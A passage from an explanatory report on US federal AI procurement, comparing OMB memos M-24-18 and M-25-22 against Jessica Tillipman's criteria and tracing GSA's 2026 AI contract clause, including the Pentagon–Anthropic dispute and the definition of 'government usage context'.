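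Agencies are partly at fault. In *Abdicated Judgment*, Tillipman writes that they could demand more transparency from vendors but rarely do. She imagines a short-staffed source selection authority who lets an AI tool evaluate the competing proposals, finds no obvious errors in its fifty-page report, and adopts it as the agency's decision. A losing company then sues, and the court asks why the winner's proposal was worth its price. The agency can only recite the tool's ratings, because the vendor controls the tool's design and training data and the license shields them.

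The official could have avoided this by writing an independent comparison of the proposals. Tillipman also wants contracts to give agencies enough information to understand how the tool applies the evaluation criteria, and a practical ability to question and override its output. Her example concerns AI that helps the government buy things, but an agency would face much the same problem if a claimant asked why the disability tool had recommended denial.

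### How the memo compares with her criteria

In her Washington Technology essay, Tillipman names four protections that the government struggles to secure when it buys AI commercially: transparency, audit rights, data protection and safeguards against lock-in. She does not compare them with M-24-18, so every match in the table is an inference from her criteria and the memo's text.

| Tillipman's criterion | Nearest provisions in M-24-18 | What an agency could still accept |
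|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Information needed to monitor high-risk AI, with eight categories to consider | A contract without some of the categories, if no law or policy required them |
| Audit rights | Access for testing, or detailed results from the vendor, and regular monitoring | Testing by the vendor instead of the agency |
| Data protection | Terms on ownership and use of data, and early involvement of privacy staff | A contract with no outright ban on training commercial AI with government data |
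| Safeguards against lock-in | Six principles, including portable data and transparent pricing | Weaker terms where a principle was not "relevant and practicable" |

The match is weakest for audit rights. Testing a tool shows the agency how it behaves, while an audit might also cover the vendor's records, including who changed the tool and when. An investigator looking into the rigged scores in the hypothetical case would need those records. The memo allowed an agency to ask for them, but its general testing provisions did not clearly require the agency to do so.

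In October 2024, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, noted much the same strengths. *OMB Finalizes Guidance on Federal Government AI Procurement* (2024) highlighted information-sharing between agencies and transparency from vendors. It described the transparency provisions as required, which oversimplifies them, because agencies only had to consider requiring many of the individual disclosures.

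Contractors' lawyers expected the memo to change negotiations. Covington pointed out that an agency might decide it needed unlimited rights to some of what a contractor delivered, and might also seek access to a system's components and underlying code for as long as necessary. Such rights go well beyond an ordinary commercial license. Miller & Chevalier told clients to expect performance-based requirements, which agencies would use to check vendors' claims before an award and monitor the product afterward.

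These forecasts suggest that the memo addressed real gaps like those Tillipman later described. But the lawyers wrote within weeks of the memo's release and could not know how many agencies would win such terms or how much they would pay for them.

### What a contract cannot settle

In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman objects to regulation by contract, meaning the use of agreements between the government and single vendors to settle questions that belong to the public. Such agreements bind only the parties that sign them and lack the public deliberation, democratic accountability and durability of a statute. Better terms would not fully answer this objection.

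Her example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make its contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use". Anthropic wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When the company refused to drop these limits, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk on 27 February. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours, then publicly amended it after a backlash.

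The amended agreement barred the Pentagon from "intentionally" using OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance, consistent with applicable laws. Tillipman shows that this wording leaves a lot open to interpretation. If an analyst asked the system to map a foreign criminal network and it also produced profiles of several Americans, the Pentagon could argue that it had not intended to monitor them. The Pentagon would also be the first to interpret the applicable laws, and often the only one doing so at the time.

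A contractor that disagreed would usually have to keep working and seek a remedy later, typically money, under the Contract Disputes Act, which covers ordinary federal contracts but not other transactions. The contractor might have a right to terminate, but by then the surveillance would already have happened.

OpenAI said it would run its models only in the cloud and keep control of the software that monitors their use. Tillipman thinks these technical controls may be the most meaningful protection available, because they could block a prohibited use before it happens. But she points out that Hegseth also told the department to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. If OpenAI's software blocked a lawful use, the published terms would not settle which side prevailed.

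Tillipman still sees some value in contract terms. In Washington Technology, she explains that repeating a legal duty in a contract can create a new remedy. For example, OpenAI generally couldn't sue to enforce other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but if its contract repeated those protections, it could claim that the government had broken the agreement. Existing law also binds the government whatever the contract says. She argues that Congress and the courts should decide how that law applies to the use of AI in surveillance, targeting and intelligence work.

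M-24-18 excluded national security systems, so it did not apply to the classified part of this dispute. For civilian AI, it was a partial alternative to regulation by contract as Tillipman defines it. OMB took public comments beforehand and published one set of requirements for all the agencies it covered, which an agency could not simply bargain away with a favored vendor. This made the memo more public than a private bargain, though it was still much less durable than a statute.

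### Did she change her mind about mandates?

In 2024, Tillipman warned against more mandates, but by 2026 she was complaining that the government had too few safeguards. According to GW TAI's summary, she says events changed her focus. In 2024 she was responding to people who wanted to add requirements, and two years later the government was removing them.

Tillipman raises concerns about staff in both periods. In *Governance as a "Blocker"*, she criticizes the Pentagon for letting officials waive oversight while retirements, buyouts and layoffs reduce the staff able to judge when a waiver is safe. She also objects that the Pentagon made "model objectivity" a main standard for purchases without giving contracting officers a way to check it. This objection is close to her 2024 complaint about giving these officials duties they cannot carry out.

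GSA's proposed AI clause in March 2026 would have added requirements. In *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, Tillipman agreed that the clause addressed real gaps, including weak exit rights and insufficient authority to test, but thought GSA had put too much into one "overburdened clause." According to the Compliance Podcast Network's summary, she said on the podcast that the clause was overdue but overly broad and potentially unworkable, and stressed the need to invest in people and integrated teams.

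So she does not oppose all mandates, although the wording of her 2024 abstract could suggest that she does. She appears to favor requirements that protect the government as a buyer and that its staff can realistically apply. These two aims are still in some tension, because even a short clause on audits and testing creates work for staff. If a vendor sent the benefits agency test results every quarter, someone there would have to know enough about AI to notice when the tool was getting worse.

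## Did the rules that replaced the memo keep its protections?

OMB's new memo on buying AI, M-25-22, kept most of what M-24-18 said about testing, privacy and vendor lock-in. It dropped the deadline for reporting incidents, the list of facts agencies were told to consider requesting from vendors, and the special terms for generative AI and biometrics. Tillipman has written less about these changes than about what the government did next, especially a GSA contract clause that went through three versions in 2026.

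### The change of memo

In January 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14179 directed OMB to revise M-24-18. Russell Vought, OMB's new director, signed the replacement, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), on 3 April 2025. It rescinded M-24-18 and tied the new rules to M-25-21, OMB's updated guidance on how agencies use AI.

M-25-22 applied only to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, 180 days after Vought signed it, and to options that agencies exercised on older contracts after that date. It has no rule for the months in between. If an agency had published its solicitation for the disability-claims tool in June 2025, neither memo's contract terms would have applied, though other OMB policies would have. M-25-22 would have applied to that contract only when the agency next renewed or extended it.

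Clauses that agencies had already written into contracts because of M-24-18 remained in force because they were binding contract terms. Agencies had 270 days, until 29 December, to update their purchasing procedures, but their new contracts had to comply three months earlier.

### What Vought kept and what he dropped

The two memos have almost the same scope. Both exclude the intelligence agencies, national security systems and AI inside common commercial products, and Vought kept the word processor as an example of such a product. The table compares the memos' main provisions.

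| Subject | M-24-18 | M-25-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI | High-impact AI |
| Vendor documentation | Information needed to monitor high-risk AI, with eight categories to consider | "Reasonable" documentation for high-impact AI, with no list |
| Testing before the award | Encouraged | Required "to the greatest extent practicable" |
| Testing during the contract | Access for the agency, or detailed results from the vendor | The same |
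| Training commercial AI on agency data | Ban recommended | Ban expected for non-public data, unless the agency consents |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, or in a timely manner based on severity | No provision |
| Vendor lock-in | Six principles, where relevant and practicable | Terms required, but their content can vary |
| Generative AI and biometrics | Specific contract terms | "Playbooks" to follow from OMB |
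| Sharing lessons | A council decides what agencies should collect | GSA builds an online repository |

Merging the two risk categories probably matters little for the claims tool, because high-impact AI includes systems that govern access to critical government services as well as those affecting safety and infrastructure. In a footnote, Vought describes high-impact AI as "the primary basis" for a decision, whereas the wording in M-24-10 was "a principal basis." A vendor might argue that a tool can be one important basis without being the primary one. But the footnote cites M-25-21 for the definition, so the argument would have to rest on that memo's wording.

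Vought went further than Young on testing by requiring agencies, as far as practicable, to test products while evaluating proposals, when they have the most bargaining power. He also kept her rule that agencies use their own test data and her advice to keep it from the vendor. But while M-24-18 said a contract could not stop an agency from disclosing test results, M-25-22 protects only disclosing them "internally," so a vendor could ask the agency to keep a bad result from the public.

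The eight categories of vendor information that M-25-22 dropped were a limited protection, because agencies only had to consider each one. Still, they gave contracting officers buying AI for the first time a useful checklist, which included performance for particular demographic groups. M-25-22 has no equivalent for that item, although it tells agencies to consider and mitigate risks to civil rights "as appropriate."

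The clearest loss is incident reporting. If an update made the claims tool misread scanned forms, under M-25-22 the vendor would have to report the fault only if the agency had put that duty in the contract. Vought tells agencies to consider asking for notice before a vendor adds new AI features, but that would not cover an existing feature that stops working.

The rules that replaced the memo also make it policy to maximize the use of American-made AI. A later OMB memo, M-26-04, carries out Trump's July 2025 order on "Preventing Woke AI," which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles."

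### Agencies that did not collect their lessons

Both memos relied on agencies learning from one another's purchases. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at GSA, which Vought had told to build the shared repository. None of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its purchases. Officials told GAO that they were not prepared to contribute to the repository because their own policies did not require them to collect lessons.

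GAO recommended that all four agencies change their policies, and they agreed. The missing lessons included contract terms on data rights and testing, which would have helped the overworked contracting officers Tillipman worries about.

The report is weaker evidence on contract terms. GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they do not represent federal buying as a whole. The 44 contracts and agreements behind them date from September 2018 to February 2025, before M-24-18's general rules took effect and before M-25-22 existed. GAO did find that agencies acquired some AI because vendors offered it, without first stating a need for it. That fits Tillipman's account of AI arriving as an upgrade to software an agency already has.

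### Cheap AI and the Pentagon's strategy

In her March 2026 essay on the GSA clause, Tillipman argues that an agency can become dependent on a vendor through its staff's habits as well as its technology. An agency might be able to export all its data and still find that nobody remembers how to work without the product. This point makes her criticism of GSA's cut-price AI deals in *Abdicated Judgment* and *Twenty-Five Cent AI* easier to understand.

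At least one of the discounts has since become less extreme. In October 2026, with an already extended deal with Anthropic nearing its end, GSA announced a 40 percent discount on the company's Claude models (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). The discount applies to charges for tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies measure use, with no minimum purchase. An agency whose use would cost $100,000 a month at the list price would pay $60,000. If the discount ended and its use stayed the same, its bill would rise by two-thirds.

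The absence of a minimum purchase fits M-25-22, in which Vought says agencies can look for vendors that don't require minimum spending. He says they can also look for vendors that avoid "exclusive discounts," because these can steer an agency's spending toward one company.

Tillipman has a different concern about the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which treats governance processes as "blockers" to eliminate. The strategy assumes that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment," meaning AI that does not fully behave as its users intend. M-25-22 exempts the Pentagon's national security systems but covers AI the department buys for ordinary office work. Officials buying that AI may therefore be told both to test and monitor it and to remove obstacles to speed.

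### GSA's first draft

In March 2026, GSA proposed a clause for its supplement to the FAR. Unlike the OMB memos, the clause would bind vendors. Tillipman found it striking that GSA was adding safeguards after the administration had spent months telling agencies to put speed first.

Tillipman judged the draft by a distinction between governance and control. Governance, as she uses the term, protects the government's ability to see what it is buying, test it, leave the vendor and keep its data. Control begins when the government dictates how the vendor builds and runs its product.

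The draft's limits on data were mostly governance measures. Tillipman distinguishes telemetry, such as response times and crashes, which a vendor needs to keep a service running, from what she calls "data dust," the record of what users ask, accept and abandon. A vendor could study this record to learn what an agency will want next and use that in its next bid. The draft banned vendors from using government data to improve their models for anyone else. Vendors compared this to lending a chef fine ingredients and then making him forget the recipes, but Tillipman replied that the recipes come from the government's own workflows.

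She also backed the government's right to test products and to leave a vendor with its data in a usable form. But several parts of the draft went too far for her:

- **Refusals.** The AI could not refuse a lawful government request because of the vendor's own policies. Vendors often block medical or legal questions because the model may be confidently wrong, so removing the block could make it harder to meet the draft's separate demand for truthful answers.
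- **Suppliers.** A small company selling a document tool built on Claude would have had to answer for Anthropic's compliance. It could also have faced claims under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages and rewards whistleblowers, over conduct it had no way to check.
- **Ownership.** The government would automatically have owned improvements and feedback connected with its data. Tillipman thought that limits on use, audit rights and portability would fit cloud-based AI better.
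- **Secret tests.** GSA could assess a system without disclosing its methods. She wanted defined criteria and a chance for the vendor to fix problems.
- **Foreign AI.** The draft turned M-25-22's preference for American products into a ban on foreign systems and components, in a market where companies routinely mix components from many countries.
- **Ideology.** The draft required "neutral, nonpartisan" AI, and the government that had titled its order "Preventing Woke AI" would have been the judge of neutrality.

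Tillipman took seriously the argument for a broad clause, which is that most agencies lack the technical and contracting skills to protect themselves with anything lighter. She proposed building those skills and writing a narrower clause that would have kept testing, disclosure, portability, supply-chain transparency, incident reporting, managed changes to the product and limits on data use. M-25-22 had dropped incident reporting eleven months earlier.

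### The phrase without a definition

GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and published a heavily revised draft clause in June, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). The March draft had applied to nearly any AI that a contractor supplied or used on a GSA contract, but the June version applied only when a large language model processed government data. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the June version's stronger protection of companies' intellectual property and its shift to risk-based screening of foreign ownership.

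In August, Tillipman (2026) called the revision "a dramatic improvement" in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*. She wrote that GSA had replaced a blunt approach with a more limited one, but had not established where the limits were.

She was referring to the term "government usage context." The clause's strictest limits applied to government data, which included the logs and other records that an AI system produces. Technical records were exempt only if they contained neither government information nor government usage context, and GSA defined neither term. GSA's March draft, *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, had the same problem because it used "government usage context" in the same way.

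Suppose the claims tool runs on a language model and its vendor keeps two logs. One records that the tool takes four seconds to read a file. The other records that in May, officers at one agency stopped opening the tool's recommendations on back injuries. The first log is mostly about the software, but the vendor can learn something from the second about how the agency works. The vendor would have decided internally which log was exempt, without having to record the decision. The agency could have asked for existing documents, but it would first have had to suspect that something was wrong.

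Tillipman proposed to define the phrase by three questions about a particular record or pattern:

1. Would the record be different, or not exist at all, if the government had not used the AI under this contract?
2. Does it show something about the government's own work, such as its priorities or methods, beyond how well the software ran?
3. If no single record does so, would the records together reasonably support a material inference about the government's nonpublic activities, workloads, priorities or methods?

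GSA would still have had to decide whether "the government" meant the agency placing the order or the government as a whole, and how important an inference had to be to count as material. A rise in queries might reveal a good deal about one small office even if it revealed nothing about the government as a whole.

She points out that a promise not to train on a customer's data may still leave the vendor free to study how the customer uses the product. By her reasoning, a vendor could obey the training ban in either OMB memo and still learn a lot from its log of that use. This is an inference from her essay, which does not discuss M-24-18.

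Tillipman raised the harder question of whether a vendor may use general lessons from its government work in other products. For example, a vendor might learn from an agency that people ignore recommendations given without reasons, and then want to add reasons to the version it sells to insurers. The draft banned using government data to improve other products, but it didn't settle when a general lesson stops being government data. She suggested adapting the rules on contractors' conflicts of interest. If the same people handled the agency's data and the commercial product, that could support an inference of misuse, which the vendor could rebut with dated plans or proof that separate teams had done the work.

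### What contractors said

GSA received more than 75 comments by the August deadline. Contractors mainly objected that the clause put duties on the wrong company. CGP (2026), a coalition of contractors, pointed out that several requirements were written as if the contractor owned and ran the language model, when most contractors only use one or build it into something else.

Companies at both ends of the supply chain made the same complaint, K. Sophie Will reported in FedScoop's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). Palantir, which runs a platform for other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it doesn't control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia worried that developers who publish models for anyone to download could not meet the clause's terms, because they may have no dealings with the government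 and never see its data. Contractors would then have to avoid their models.

At a listening session in July, GSA officials asked for specific and constructive suggestions. They wanted a clause that protected the public's data and let agencies adopt AI quickly and confidently, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Tillipman presented her three questions at the session.

### The version in effect

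GSA issued the clause in late September as a "class deviation," a departure from its regulations. Contracting officers could use it at once, and it became mandatory on 19 October 2026. It remains in force until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, so it is not much more durable than an OMB memo.

The final text adopts most of Tillipman's test. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, government usage context now covers records that exist because the government used the model under the contract, if they reveal how the government works or reasonably support a material inference about its nonpublic activities, workloads, priorities or methods. GSA also provided for judging records together. The second log in the example would almost certainly count as government usage context.

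Tillipman told FedScoop that she was "obviously thrilled" with the added clarity but thought a lot of work remained (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). The definition refers to "the Government," and that term alone does not make clear whether it means one agency or all of them. The definition also covers only which records are protected, not what a vendor may do with general lessons. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) includes no rule on such lessons in its list of changes, although a news story could have left one out.

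GSA also addressed some of Tillipman's March objections. It removed most of the language on "unbiased AI principles," and she responded, "Hallelujah." She thought GSA did so because the requirement was unworkable, but noted that the executive order limits how much the agency can change. The vendor must now make reasonable efforts to have the model prioritize accuracy and objectivity and indicate uncertainty. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content." Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she could not determine exactly what that phrase means.

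GSA seems to have moved away from what Tillipman wanted on testing. The June draft let the government suspend a model until the vendor had satisfactorily dealt with its problems. The final text lets the government suspend it "at any time."

A vendor now passes the clause's terms down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and it must make its "best efforts" to vet them. This is narrower than the March draft, but it may not help the small company selling a tool built on Claude. If the agency's documents pass through Anthropic's systems, Anthropic handles government data, and the small company still has to get Anthropic to accept the clause's terms. Nvidia got part of what it wanted. The passed-down rules on foreign control exempt models whose code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are all public, but not models for which only the weights are public.

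The clause restores some of the reporting that M-25-22 dropped. Vendors have 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, and seven days to report a change that makes the model materially more biased, less safe or less accurate. If an update made the claims tool misread scanned forms, the seven-day rule could apply if the harm was large enough. That deadline is longer than M-24-18's main one.

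The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service. An agency that buys through GSA may therefore get better data terms than it could have negotiated on its own. Tillipman's *Buying Blind* described the difficulty of getting such terms alone. A GSA spokesperson said the revisions reduced duplicate burdens and made the clause more commercially workable. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw "many improvements" but still expected parts of the clause to hamper companies that wanted to sell to the government.

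GSA narrowed the clause to language models partly to meet such complaints. The March draft would also have covered facial recognition and the statistical models that agencies use to score applications. Because the final clause excludes these, an agency buying a statistical tool for claims must rely on M-25-22 alone when deciding what to ask for.
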